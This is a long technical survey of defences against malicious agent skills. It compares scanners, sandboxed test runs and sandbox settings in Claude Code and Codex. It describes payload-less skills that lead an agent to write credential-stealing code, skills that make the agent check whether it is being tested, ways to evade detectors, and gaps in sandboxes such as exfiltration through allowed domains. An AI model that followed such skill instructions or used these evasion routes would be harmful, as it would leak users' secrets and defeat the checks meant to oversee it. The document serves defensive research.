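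Semia has a language model describe the skill as a list of simple facts about its actions, data, secrets and approval steps. A program checks that the facts fit together, turns them back into English and measures how much of the original text they cover. If they cover too little, the model tries again, up to five times. Semia then applies eleven fixed rules to the accepted facts to find dangerous paths. Seven of the rules describe weaknesses in skills written in good faith, and four describe tricks that malicious authors use.

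On 541 real skills, Semia found 97.7% of the 301 that annotators had labelled risky. It also flagged 54 of the 240 labelled clean, which put its precision at 84.5%. Its F1 score was 90.6%, compared with 70.7% when the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the skills directly, and 86.6% with the translation but no retries. Because the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the translation helped. The size of the benefit is less certain, because two of the researchers labelled the skills using the same eleven categories that Semia's rules cover.

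A high score on this test is weak evidence that a tool can catch malicious authors. Of the 301 risky skills, 278 lacked an approval step for a powerful action. Wen and colleagues found at least one critical risk in more than half of the 13,728 skills they collected, so a marketplace that blocked every skill Semia flagged would lose much of its catalogue. The findings are more useful to a company that wants to install a skill and needs to know which actions should require approval.

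One of Semia's rules suits payload-less attacks. It fires when a skill reads a file that holds credentials and also contacts an untrusted address, even if the instructions show no data passing between the two. Wen and colleagues reason that the agent's model can carry the data from one action to the other in its context. The rule therefore covers cases where the model reads the settings, summarises them in its own words and sends the summary. However, Semia still has to recognise the file as sensitive, and the rule will also fire on many legitimate skills that read an access key in order to use an online service. Semia caught all the labelled cases of this kind, but there were only six.

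### Declared permissions and expected behaviour

A reviewer can judge a predicted action more easily with a statement of what the skill is supposed to do. *Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories* (2026) proposes a four-stage review. The last stage compares a skill with its "allowed-tools" list to check that it uses only the resources it needs.

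That list is too coarse to expose the agenda skill. It names only tools, and the harmful script needs no more than file access and the shell, which an honest agenda skill might well declare. Requiring authors to fill in the list could even backfire in Claude Code, where the list waives permission prompts.

A narrower declaration would help more. Suppose the agenda skill's author had to list the folders the skill reads and the addresses it contacts. A malicious author could list only the folder of meeting notes and no addresses, but then the predicted upload would contradict the declaration. Adding the settings file and the test address would remove the contradiction, but anyone could then ask why an agenda requires them. A framework could later enforce the same declaration while the agent works.

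Semia already checks some promises that authors make in prose, such as that a skill is read-only or never uses the network. It found a skill for making shell commands safer that was described as consisting only of instructions and executing nothing, but whose package contained installation scripts that edited files and built software on the user's computer.

A tool can also infer the permissions a skill ought to need. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for small models that run on a company's own machines, so private skills need not go to an outside service. Fixed analysers collect the sensitive behaviours in a package. A small model reads SKILL.md, infers the skill's purpose and the abilities it requires, and then compares the observed behaviours with those expectations. For example, network access is normal for a skill that deploys software but surprising in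 one that formats documents. This method beat asking the same small models directly for a verdict in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and its F1 score reached 0.807 on malicious skills from real marketplaces.

The agenda skill would test the weakest part of this design, its reliance on fixed analysers to detect the upload. The small model would probably infer correctly that agendas need no network access. But the analysers look mainly for suspicious code, hidden content and known ways of manipulating an agent. If they miss a plain English sentence about settings, the model has no behaviour to compare with its expectation.

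### Whether these methods catch payload-less skills

None of these evaluations reports a separate detection rate for payload-less skills. The table shows how close each one comes.

| Evaluation | Malicious or risky skills in the test | Relation to payload-less attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 91, mostly built by the researchers | Attacks in prose, in code and in both, with one overall detection rate |
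| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 117 from two earlier collections | Prose and scripts together, with one overall detection rate |
| Wen and colleagues | 301 from a real marketplace | Mostly skills that lack an approval step |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 21 in the final laboratory test | Malicious instructions inserted into harmless skills |
| Yang and colleagues, OASB dataset | 93 | Mainly natural language, but not written to evade a language model |

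OASB comes closest, so the most relevant of these results is the 96.8% that Cisco's scanner reached on it with a language model. Other benchmarks may make prose attacks look easier to recognise than they are. For example, Guo and colleagues kept a prompt-injection skill in MalSkillBench if the attack worked or if the test agent noticed it, so some of the prose attacks are included because a language model had already spotted them.

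A good judge would probably catch many payload-less skills designed to evade only code scanners. Attackers who know the detector can still get past it. In September, *PRETEXT* (Kaiser and Dhar, 2026) showed success rates of up to 97% against a fixed detector and 77% against one that kept learning. The false-positive rate of the detector that kept learning rose as high as 62%. A marketplace that publishes its scanner's prompts and thresholds should assume that some attackers have practised against them.

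LLM judges and tools such as SCS are versions of the intent check that Liu and colleagues proposed in the payload-less study. Nobody has published a test of any of these versions on the study's 12 skills, which would be the obvious place to start.

Twelve skills would not be enough to establish a high detection rate, though. If a verifier caught every one of *n* independently written payload-less skills, the result would support a detection rate of at least 95% (with 95% confidence) only when

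0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 59

Each malicious skill in such a test should have a harmless twin that performs a similar upload for a good reason. The agenda skill's twin might send the finished agenda to the team's own calendar, as stated in its description. A verifier that flags both skills is flagging uploads in general, and its users will soon start to ignore it.

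## Running the package in a test environment before trusting it

A tester can install the skill on a machine with no real secrets, give an agent an ordinary request and record what happens. This shows what the skill's instructions lead the agent to do, which even a good reviewer can only predict. Code that the agent writes during the conversation is not in the package for a scanner to find, but when it runs, a system call monitor can record what it does, however the author worded SKILL.md.

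A test also shows what a reviewer would otherwise have to guess, such as exactly which data the agent sends and to which address. But a malicious skill that stays inactive during the test looks the same as a harmless one, so a clean result is weaker evidence than an alarm.

### How SkillDetonate works

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced SkillDetonate, a tool that detects malicious skills by running them and observing their effects. They designed it to withstand SkillCloak, their tool for disguising malicious skills.

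SkillDetonate installs the skill in a container and starts an ordinary coding agent. The published tests used the open-source agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. A virtual file system handles every attempt to open a file. Files in the skill's own folder open normally. When the agent or one of its scripts opens a file on the tester's list of sensitive files, such as a login key, it receives a marker instead of the contents. Because the marker is a meaningless label, such as #data1, no real secret enters the container. Any other file outside the skill's folder appears not to exist.

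SkillDetonate uses the markers to track information flow. It records the system calls of every program in the container and builds a graph of which programs read and wrote which files. If a program reads marked data, the tool treats every file that the program writes afterwards as marked too, so an attacker can't evade tracking by encoding, compressing or encrypting the data. The tool also follows marked values from one variable to the next within a program.

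Markers also help when data passes through the model, where a tracker that follows only a script's variables would lose it. The model has received only the marker, so any later command that contains the marker must have drawn on the sensitive file. This method would probably miss a leak if the model paraphrased the file and left out the marker, because the monitor would record an upload but find no marked data in it.

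Some malicious skills create further instructions while they run, for example by unpacking a hidden file. A scanner that reads the skill's folder before installation can't see these instructions. When a new instruction file appears in the folder, SkillDetonate gives it to the same agent to carry out. Ji and colleagues call this "on-demand closure lift".

Two fixed rules then decide the verdict, without asking a language model for its opinion:

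- **Confidentiality:** marked data must not reach an outside address unless the address is on a list of trusted ones.
- **Integrity:** the skill may write only to permitted folders, and it may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

If the tester lists the settings file in the agenda example as sensitive and treats the test address as an outside server, the agent's script reads the file, receives a marker and sends it to the address, which breaks the confidentiality rule. If the tester forgets to list the file, the script finds no file and has nothing to send, so the skill passes. SkillDetonate thus depends on the tester's lists much as SCS, the prose-translating scanner, depends on recognising sensitive paths. The list of trusted addresses matters too, because a legitimate skill that logs in to an online service also sends a secret to an outside address.

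Two details are worth checking before relying on such a tool. Ji and colleagues describe markers only for files, but many programs keep their passwords in environment variables, which would need markers too. They also describe the integrity rule in terms of downloaded binaries (compiled programs). A short loader written by a model might instead download a plain-text script and run it with a program that is already installed, and the rule should cover that case.

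### Detection rates and what each part contributes

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills from the benchmark that accompanies *SkillJect* (2026), a method for generating malicious skills automatically. They ran each skill in its original form and in two forms disguised by SkillCloak, which either rewrote the suspicious parts or packed them away until the agent ran the skill. They also tested 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces in the same three forms. They compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a plain coding agent that they asked whether each skill was malicious.

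| Measure | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect, original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| SkillJect, rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SkillJect, packed | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| Harmless SkillJect skills flagged, average | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Real malicious skills, average | 87.3% | 39.4% | 73.4% |
| Time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |

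SkillDetonate caught an average of 96.7% of skills across the three SkillJect forms, and the disguises barely affected it. It also caught 89.3% of the skills disguised by a separate method it was not designed to resist.

The 2% false-positive rate is less certain. It comes from 3 alarms in 150 runs, but those runs covered only 50 different skills. One of the 50 raised an alarm in its original form, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Ji and colleagues did not run harmless skills from real marketplaces, and popular skills that upload files for good reasons would be a harder test.

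The 87.3% detection rate for real skills is also somewhat inflated. The researchers left out 81 of the collection's 703 malicious skills because they could not reproduce the effects on a single Linux machine. They argue that this omission makes their detection rate a lower bound. But a marketplace using the same setup would presumably have missed most of those skills, and counting all 81 as misses lowers the rate to about 77%.

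Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of real malicious skills that weren't disguised, compared with 87.6% for SkillDetonate, and took about a seventh of the time. Its detection rate fell to about 10% with either disguise. A marketplace has good reason to use both tools, since many attackers don't disguise their skills.

Ji and colleagues then removed parts of SkillDetonate to measure what each contributed. Without information-flow tracking, the tool still caught 95.8% of the malicious SkillJect skills, but false positives rose from 2% to 16% because it could no longer distinguish a skill that reads a sensitive file and separately uses the network from one that sends that file over the network. Without the step that runs newly written instructions, detection of packed skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%, while detection of the other two forms hardly changed.

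### Whether the results carry over to payload-less skills

Neither collection consisted of payload-less skills. The *SkillJect* method hides the payload in a helper script and adds a short passage to SKILL.md that presents the script as a required first step. Most of the real skills delivered finished malware. Guo and colleagues, who collected them for MalSkillBench, found that 86.3% told the agent or user to install a fake prerequisite. The claim that SkillDetonate would work against payload-less attacks is therefore an inference.

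The inference is reasonable for the monitoring, because a script that reads a key and uploads it makes similar system calls whether an attacker bundled it or a model just wrote it. Neither of SkillDetonate's rules depends on where the script came from.

Testing is less reliable when the agent must first write the malicious script, because it may not do so in every run. With GLM-5 in Claude Code, for example, Liu and colleagues' payload-less skills leaked the targeted secrets in only 37.67% of runs. A tester who ran each skill once would usually have seen no such leak.

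Repeating the test raises the chance of seeing at least one leak. At that rate, three independent runs would give a chance of about 76%, and five would give 91%. With GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, where the rate of full leaks was 77.67%, two such runs would give 95%. The real gains are probably smaller because repeated runs of one skill are unlikely to be fully independent.

MalSkillBench gives some evidence about attacks that consist only of instructions. Guo and colleagues wanted proof that the skills they generated were malicious, so they included only those that passed a test run. Most skills came with a list of expected signs, such as an address the skill should contact or a file it should open. The researchers installed each skill in OpenCode inside a container and sent a request that matched its advertised purpose. They traced the system calls of the agent and every program it started for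 up to six minutes. They then used fixed rules to search for the expected signs and asked GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the malicious behaviour had occurred. A skill passed if the rules found a sign or if the model reported a confidence of at least 0.7 that the behaviour had occurred.

Of the candidates with malicious code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of those with malicious content only in their instructions. Some in the instruction-only group were meant to change an agent's role or goals. Of those in this group that called for conventional malicious behaviour, such as stealing passwords or files, 88.2% passed.

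That last subgroup is the closest to payload-less attacks, but the 88.2% figure doesn't measure how often an agent wrote and ran harmful code. For instruction-only skills, the check examined the agent's written output, not its system calls, and a skill also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused. Guo and colleagues also rewrote failed skills and tried them again. They knew what each skill was supposed to do, whereas a marketplace testing a stranger's skill wouldn't know which signs to look for.

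### When the test agent does not follow the instructions

Ji and colleagues examined every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate had missed. In most cases, the agent had read the malicious instruction but not carried it out, so the monitor had nothing to record. The researchers attribute this to natural language and say that none of the misses reveals a flaw in SkillDetonate's design. That distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to install a skill, because a missed skill passes the test whatever the reason.

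Testing with a safer agent can miss malicious skills because the agent doesn't carry out their attacks. In the Claude Code runs by Zhuang and colleagues, Claude Haiku carried out more than twice as many attacks as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a tool that counts only completed actions would have found far more malicious skills with Haiku. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special test agent that follows every instruction and explores every branch. This agent would help find malicious skills, but a company would still have to test the model it uses to know its own exposure.

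Another solution is to count a justified refusal as evidence against the skill. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a tool that does this. In one test, a skill was presented as a way to tidy up reports. The agent inspected the skill's scripts, found code that would send the agent's own login details to a remote server, and refused to run it. No data left the machine, but the tool still classified the skill as harmful and noted that the agent had blocked the attack. The tool has a separate verdict, "uncertain", for runs that are incomplete or do not support a confident judgement. A marketplace should use a similar category, because a run that crashed before the agent reached the relevant instruction is not evidence that the skill is safe.

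Refusals need careful handling because an agent may refuse for a bad reason or describe a danger that the skill does not contain. *The Devil Wears Markdown* presents a detector that scores this evidence. The test agent, Claude Opus 4.8, must run only safe steps, skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. If the agent records refusing to send passwords, the detector looks for a matching instruction in the skill's files. A refusal that the detector cannot trace to a specific instruction or command adds at most 25 points out of 100, below the alarm threshold of 35.

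The detector then passes the evidence from the test run to a group of language models, which give the final verdict. The study compared verdicts with and without that evidence on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and test run | 63 | 5 |
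| Contents, test run and static analysis | 68 | 5 |

The test run appears to have helped a lot, especially with false alarms. But Opus 4.8 read the skill during the test, while versions of Qwen gave the verdict. Some of the improvement may have come from having a stronger model read the skill, and the study did not separate that from the effect of running it. The study also ran each skill only once.

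Counting refusals does not help when the agent overlooks the malicious step, because the record then contains neither a harmful action nor a refusal. The tester has to try another request or another model.

### When the test environment lacks something the attack needs

Ji and colleagues attribute other misses to the test environment. Some skills did nothing because they needed a live server, an access key or an account that the researchers had not set up. A few more ran past the 15-minute limit. The attackers' server may also have gone offline by the time of the test, although it could return later.

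Lan and Xiao's tool tries to supply what a skill needs. First, a language model reads the package and lists the files, accounts and services the skill might access. The tool then writes requests to exercise those parts and puts suitable files and fake credentials in the container. If the skill expects an application that the container lacks, such as a Gmail command, the tool provides a stand-in that records how the agent tries to use it. If a run fails for a technical reason, another model tries to repair the setup and reruns the test.

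A skill that organises files and sends certain ones away for "review", for example, looks like routine file management when run on an empty machine. If the tester adds a file of login details of the type that the skill selects, the record shows the agent picking it up and sending it out.

The tool caught 88% of 50 malicious OpenClaw skills and flagged 8% of 50 harmless ones. The best static scanner tested caught 70% and flagged 12%. When the researchers removed the tool's library of known attack patterns and notes from earlier runs, detection fell to 82% and false positives doubled to 16%. These differences amount to three malicious and four harmless skills, so they are only weak evidence that the library helps.

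SkillDetonate's markers are easy to follow but don't look like passwords, so a program that checks the format of its input could stop before sending anything. A canary that looks like a real key avoids this problem. But a tester who only searches the outgoing traffic for the canary would miss it if it were encrypted, so the tester still needs to track it through the program.

### When the skill waits for a particular request

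A skill's malicious behavior can also stay inactive until a user makes a certain kind of request. The agenda skill's author might have asked for the summary of settings only when the meeting notes concern a budget. A tester who supplied notes about a picnic would then see a good agenda and no upload.

Trying more random requests is a slow way to find the trigger. If the trigger occurs in 1% of ordinary requests, 20 random requests would miss it 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require 299 requests. At 153 seconds per request, testing one skill would take almost 13 hours.

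Reading the skill first makes it much quicker to find a request that triggers the attack. In a payload-less attack, the agent has to learn the trigger condition from somewhere, and if it is in SKILL.md, a reviewer can find it and write a request that meets it, such as one about a budget. Lan and Xiao's tool automates this approach, although they acknowledge that untested inputs or long interactions could still trigger an attack. Review and testing work better together because a reviewer who cannot decide whether an instruction is harmful can at least identify the request to test to find out.

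The trigger may also be a change made after the test, such as the malicious update to an outside package that Li and colleagues describe. SkillDetonate excludes such cases by assuming that the malicious behaviour comes entirely from the skill's own files. For those files, it suggests recording a hash when they are checked and comparing it before each run. This would detect later edits but would also stop skills that legitimately update themselves. It would not detect a change to an outside page or package, so the tester would have to fix the page or package at a particular version or test it again.

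### Skills that detect or learn from the test

Ordinary malware often checks for signs that it is in a test environment and acts harmlessly if it finds them. Ji and colleagues warn that skills make the problem worse, because a skill can instruct the agent itself to work out whether it is being tested. A skill can also try to persuade the agent to stop or to leave out the harmful step. They recommend varied and realistic environments, fake services and repeated runs with differently worded requests, but don't claim that these measures would expose every such skill.

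To test their runtime tool against attackers who revise their skills, Lan and Xiao had a model rewrite 20 malicious skills over several rounds while preserving the harmful behaviour. The two static scanners detected all 20 at first and none after one or two rounds, while the runtime tool continued to detect 19 or 20. The result shows that changes designed to fool a scanner rarely fool a test run. It doesn't show that the runtime tool would resist attackers who can see its verdicts, because in each round the researchers kept the version that best evaded the static scanners.

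In a study of SandyClaw, a commercial testing service, the attacker did have that information. Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw* explains that the customer uploads a skill, chooses a model and writes a test request. The service runs the skill with a live agent and records the model's actions, file access, attempts to read credentials and network traffic, which it decrypts. Four detection engines, together with Permiso's own rules, then analyse the record. The customer receives the verdict with the full record and can look up earlier verdicts on the same skill. The test covers only what the customer thinks to ask for.

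In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested SandyClaw on five skills that steer a coding agent towards a software package chosen by the attacker, which they call dependency steering. The attack only partly resembles a payload-less one, because the model writes the line that imports the package but any malware would be in the package. SandyClaw classified all five skills as malicious. Two static scanners missed all five, and a third rated them low risk. Of the four tools that used a language model or another learned classifier, only Snyk's flagged them.

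The researchers then used SandyClaw's explanations to revise a skill for one model. The overall verdict fell from "malicious" to "suspicious", and the test-run result changed to "benign". The revised skill still made the model choose the attacker's package in 65.52% of programming tasks, down from about 90%. On its page, Permiso rates the service's resistance to evasion as high because behaviour is observable, but this experiment suggests that an attacker with access to the service can reduce what the test observes.

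Five skills are too few to establish a detection rate, and the study reports no results for harmless skills. SandyClaw also uses a language model in its analysis, so it is unclear how much running the skills contributed to its success. A marketplace could make it harder for attackers to practice evading detection by giving publishers only a brief verdict and limiting how often they can resubmit a skill, but this would also make it harder for honest publishers to fix a false alarm.

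### Testing 10,000 skills in two stages

Running every new skill in a large marketplace would be slow, so a faster check could select the ones to test. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 95 are malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports the same share of confirmed cases on ClawHub, although the true share is probably higher because the researchers checked only skills their scanner had flagged.

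An LLM judge first reads every skill and, at the rates from AgentTrap, flags 87.9% of malicious skills and 4% of harmless ones. The marketplace then tests only the flagged skills with SkillDetonate, which catches 87.3% of malicious skills and flags 2% of harmless ones.

| Stage | Malicious skills | Harmless skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skills | 95 | 9,905 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 95 × 0.879 = 83.5 | 9,905 × 0.04 = 396.2 | about 480 |
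| Flagged again by the test run | 83.5 × 0.873 = 72.9 | 396.2 × 0.02 = 7.9 | about 81 |

The marketplace gets about 81 alarms, 73 of them correct. At 153 seconds per skill on one machine, the test runs take about 20 hours, while testing all 10,000 skills would take 425 hours. The two stages miss about 22 malicious skills, roughly half at each stage.

Each method alone would produce far more false alarms. The judge would flag 480 skills, of which only about 84, fewer than one in five, would be malicious. Testing all 10,000 skills would catch about 83 malicious ones but also flag 198 harmless ones. Compared with testing every skill, using both methods misses about 10 more malicious skills but avoids about 190 false alarms and saves the marketplace 405 hours of testing.

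The calculation assumes that the two methods make independent errors. For malicious skills, this assumption makes only a moderate difference. The total number missed could fall to about 12 if both methods tended to miss the same skills, and would rise to about 24 if they never missed the same one.

The number of false alarms depends much more on the assumption. A harmless skill that uploads private files could easily trigger both methods. In the worst case, the judge would flag all 198 harmless skills that the test run flags, and only 27% of the marketplace's 271 alarms would be correct. The marketplace could estimate the actual percentage by having people check a sample of the skills that both methods flag.

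The rates also come from different collections, none of which was made up of payload-less skills. If test agents often fail to write the harmful code on the first attempt, the second stage would miss more than the table suggests. Running each skill five times would reduce those misses but increase testing time to about 102 hours. If one alarm in five runs were enough to reject a skill, the second stage's false-positive rate could also rise from 2% to nearly 10%.

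Some of the missed skills would never be tested, because the judge had cleared them. Others would pass the test and might then look safer to users, so even a tested skill should run in a permanent sandbox.

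## Limiting what generated code can reach

A sandbox can stop a payload-less attack that nobody has recognised. The agenda script can open the settings file only through the operating system, which can deny access. The operating system applies the same limits to code from an attacker, a developer or a model, so clever wording in SKILL.md doesn't help the attacker at this stage. Anthropic notes in its sandbox documentation for Claude Code that the boundary holds regardless of which command the model runs.

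Somebody still has to decide which files the code can use, which addresses it can contact, where to keep credentials, and whether to discard the environment afterwards.

### Files

An agent that edits a project has to write to the project's folder but rarely anywhere else. If generated code could write anywhere, it could add commands to a shell startup file, and they would run outside the sandbox the next time the user opened a terminal. Some files inside the project are just as dangerous to leave writable, such as the agent's own settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex keep many of these files read-only, even in folders that the agent can otherwise edit.

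NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires blocking writes outside the workspace and writes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends limits on reading but doesn't require them, perhaps because stolen data does little harm if the code can't send it out. But network limits have gaps, so a defender worried about credential theft should treat limits on reading as mandatory too.

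A limit on shell commands may not cover the agent's other tools. Claude Code's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. The model could read the settings with that tool and then write the summary into its script as ordinary text, so the script would not need to open a forbidden file. The defender has to block the file in both the sandbox and the permission rules, or run the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox.

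### Network addresses

An allowlist specifies the addresses that code can contact, and the sandbox blocks all others. Claude Code enforces its list with a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks the hostname of each connection. The operating system blocks every other route, so a script that doesn't use the proxy can't connect. Neither can legitimate programs that don't use it, including most database drivers.

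Codex has two network settings that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that one gives commands network access and the other enforces a list of domains. A user who turns on only the first gives commands unrestricted internet access.

Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, and in its ordinary interactive mode it asks the user about each new domain. A plain "yes" allows that domain for the rest of the session, so scripts that the model writes later can reach it too. NVIDIA recommends asking every time, but warns that frequent prompts lead people to approve requests without reading them. A short list agreed in advance avoids both problems, provided the user sets Claude Code to refuse every other domain without asking.

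### Credentials

Security guides often advise developers to supply passwords through environment variables instead of writing them in source code. This protects the passwords if the source code leaks, but it offers little protection against code running on the same machine, because a program normally passes a copy of its environment variables to every program it starts. A script that the agent runs may therefore start with the passwords already in its memory. Limits on file access don't help, because the script doesn't need to open a file. Liu and colleagues targeted these variables in their payload-less experiment.

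By default, Codex passes commands all environment variables except those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. This filter would let through DATABASE_URL, which often contains a password. It also breaks some legitimate tools. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, describes tools that need GITHUB_TOKEN failing with an unexplained login error, which gives users a reason to switch the filter off. A safer approach, described in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, is to start with no variables and add only those the task needs.

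When a task requires a credential, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a meaningless placeholder and have its proxy insert the real value into requests to approved hosts. A script that uploaded its variables to an unapproved server would send only the placeholder, if the connection succeeded at all. This feature, called masking, depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Unless the user names the hosts for each credential, the proxy inserts the real value into requests to every allowed domain.

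Code inside a sandbox can sometimes use a credential that it can't read. Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in a small virtual machine, keeps the user's SSH keys (login keys for other computers) outside that machine. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports that code inside can still log in with those keys through the host, because ordinary work such as uploading a project to a Git server requires it. An attacker couldn't copy the keys but could use them while the sandbox was running. Credentials therefore need narrow permissions, such as access to a single project, wherever they are kept.

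### Discarding the environment

Deleting the environment after each task removes anything an attack left behind for later. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, an altered startup file disappears with the sandbox.

The project folder is usually kept because the user wants the agent's work. @IT notes that Docker Sandboxes shares this folder live with the user's computer by default, so an altered Git hook remains there, and that Git's usual list of changes doesn't show the hook. Users can instead give the agent its own copy of the project. Supported agents also share a folder of skills between sandboxes unless the user disables this, so a skill altered in one sandbox can affect the next. Ning and colleagues' delayed attacks, in which one session altered a skill and a later session did the harm, could spread this way.

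Discarding the environment can't recall data that has already left, so it is no substitute for network limits.

### The canary under three settings

Suppose the tester in the agenda example keeps the canary in the settings file and adds another in an environment variable. The model writes a script that collects both and sends them to the test address. The table shows what should happen under three configurations.

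| Setting | Canary in the settings file | Canary in the environment variable |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Arrives at the test address | Arrives at the test address |
| File limits only, with the settings file blocked | The script can't open the file | Arrives at the test address |
| File and network limits, with credentials outside the sandbox | The script can't open the file | The script has no real value to send, and the connection fails |

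With only file limits, the user might believe the secrets were safe because the script couldn't read the settings file. The last setting also helps if the tester forgets to block that file, because the script could then read the canary but couldn't send it.

The listening program in this example runs on the tester's own computer. Claude Code and Codex both have special rules for local connections, so a failed connection to this program doesn't prove that the list of internet addresses works. The tester should repeat the experiment with an outside server that they control.

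### AgentBound's measurements

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on agents' add-on tools. They wrote an MCP server that tried to steal an SSH key. Without limits, it sent the key out. When they blocked network access, it read the key but couldn't send it, and when they blocked access to the key file, it couldn't read the key.

AgentBound gives each server a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks access to everything else.

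The researchers also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They reported that AgentBound stopped the attacks on 8 servers and failed on 5. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them. The failures included attacks that stayed within the permissions. In one, a tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another wallet, which required only a service the agent was already allowed to use. The researchers wrote the manifests for 10 of the 14 servers by hand during testing, so the results reflect well-chosen limits, and ordinary users may choose worse ones.

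A language model can draft the manifests. The researchers generated them for 296 popular servers and sent 96 to the servers' developers. Most developers never replied, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on about 21 clear answers, 17 accepting the manifest and 4 rejecting it. In a separate comparison with 48 handwritten manifests, 28 of the generated ones matched exactly. Most of the differences were capabilities missing from the generated manifests, which would stop a server from working but wouldn't give it excessive access.

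According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access and 79.6% need to read environment variables. At least 62.7% therefore need both (83.1 + 79.6 − 100), which may be all that malicious code needs to steal credentials. Listing these general capabilities in a manifest would do little to protect the servers' users unless the manifest also limited access to particular variables and addresses.

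The container added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation. These delays are negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. However, AgentBound confines only MCP servers. The agenda script runs through the agent's own shell, so confining it would require a sandbox around the shell or the whole agent.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

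The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the user's computer. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles system calls.

| Type | What it isolates | What it still shares | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | The files and addresses available to selected programs | The kernel and installed software | Little setup, but some programs fail |
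| Container | Also the file system and installed software | The kernel and any folders the user connects | Preparing the container and choosing what to connect |
| Virtual machine | Also the kernel | The physical hardware and any folders the user connects | Memory and storage for another operating system, and more maintenance |

Process-level sandboxes and containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Anthropic compares these options and recommends a virtual machine for organisations whose security policies require this separation.

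A payload-less skill that steals passwords doesn't need to attack the kernel, so the credentials and network access available to it matter more than the type of sandbox. A virtual machine that contains the user's credentials and has open network access would let it succeed, while a process-level sandbox with no credentials and a short network allowlist would probably stop it.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic warns that it isn't sufficient by itself for fully unattended work. A separate program, still a research preview, uses the same technology to sandbox the entire Claude Code process, including its file tools and MCP servers. Containers and virtual machines can also isolate the whole process.

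### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex's sandbox is on by default, but users have to turn on Claude Code's. The table shows Claude Code's defaults with its sandbox on and Codex's defaults on a user's own computer.

| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can read | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | OpenAI lists no general limit |
| Files that commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders if the project uses version control; otherwise, OpenAI recommends read-only mode |
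| Network | No domains allowed in advance | Off |
| Environment variables | All, unless the user lists exceptions | All except names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN |

Liu and colleagues describe Claude Code as strictly sandboxed, but its sandbox is off by default. Unless they turned it on, the lower attack rates they measured may reflect other restrictions. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well the sandbox works.

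Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't guarantee that every command runs inside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to retry it outside. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so the user may not see a prompt. A strict mode disables these retries. The sandbox doesn't work on native Windows, where users need a Linux environment or a container.

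Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. On a user's own computer, however, Codex stores its login credentials in a file by default, so users should block commands from reading that file or store the credentials in the operating system's keyring.

Most evidence about how often people switch off protections is anecdotal, but the documentation shows when they might be tempted to. Codex users can turn on network access to install software, or choose what OpenAI calls full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Claude Code users can exempt programs that fail in the sandbox, such as the container tool Docker. An exempted program has the same access as the user, and a broad exemption can let the model write a file and have the exempted program run it outside the sandbox.

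Asking users whether they trust a project is also a weak safeguard. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever Security says coding assistants are unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

### What can still go wrong

Malicious code can send data out through a service that the sandbox allows. Anthropic gives github.com as an example, because many projects need it and anyone can open an account there. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname without reading the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish an upload to the user's project from one to an attacker's. A company can install its own proxy to inspect the contents, but that proxy would still need a way to recognise private data. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is more reliable, although it doesn't protect private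 documents that the agent needs for its work.

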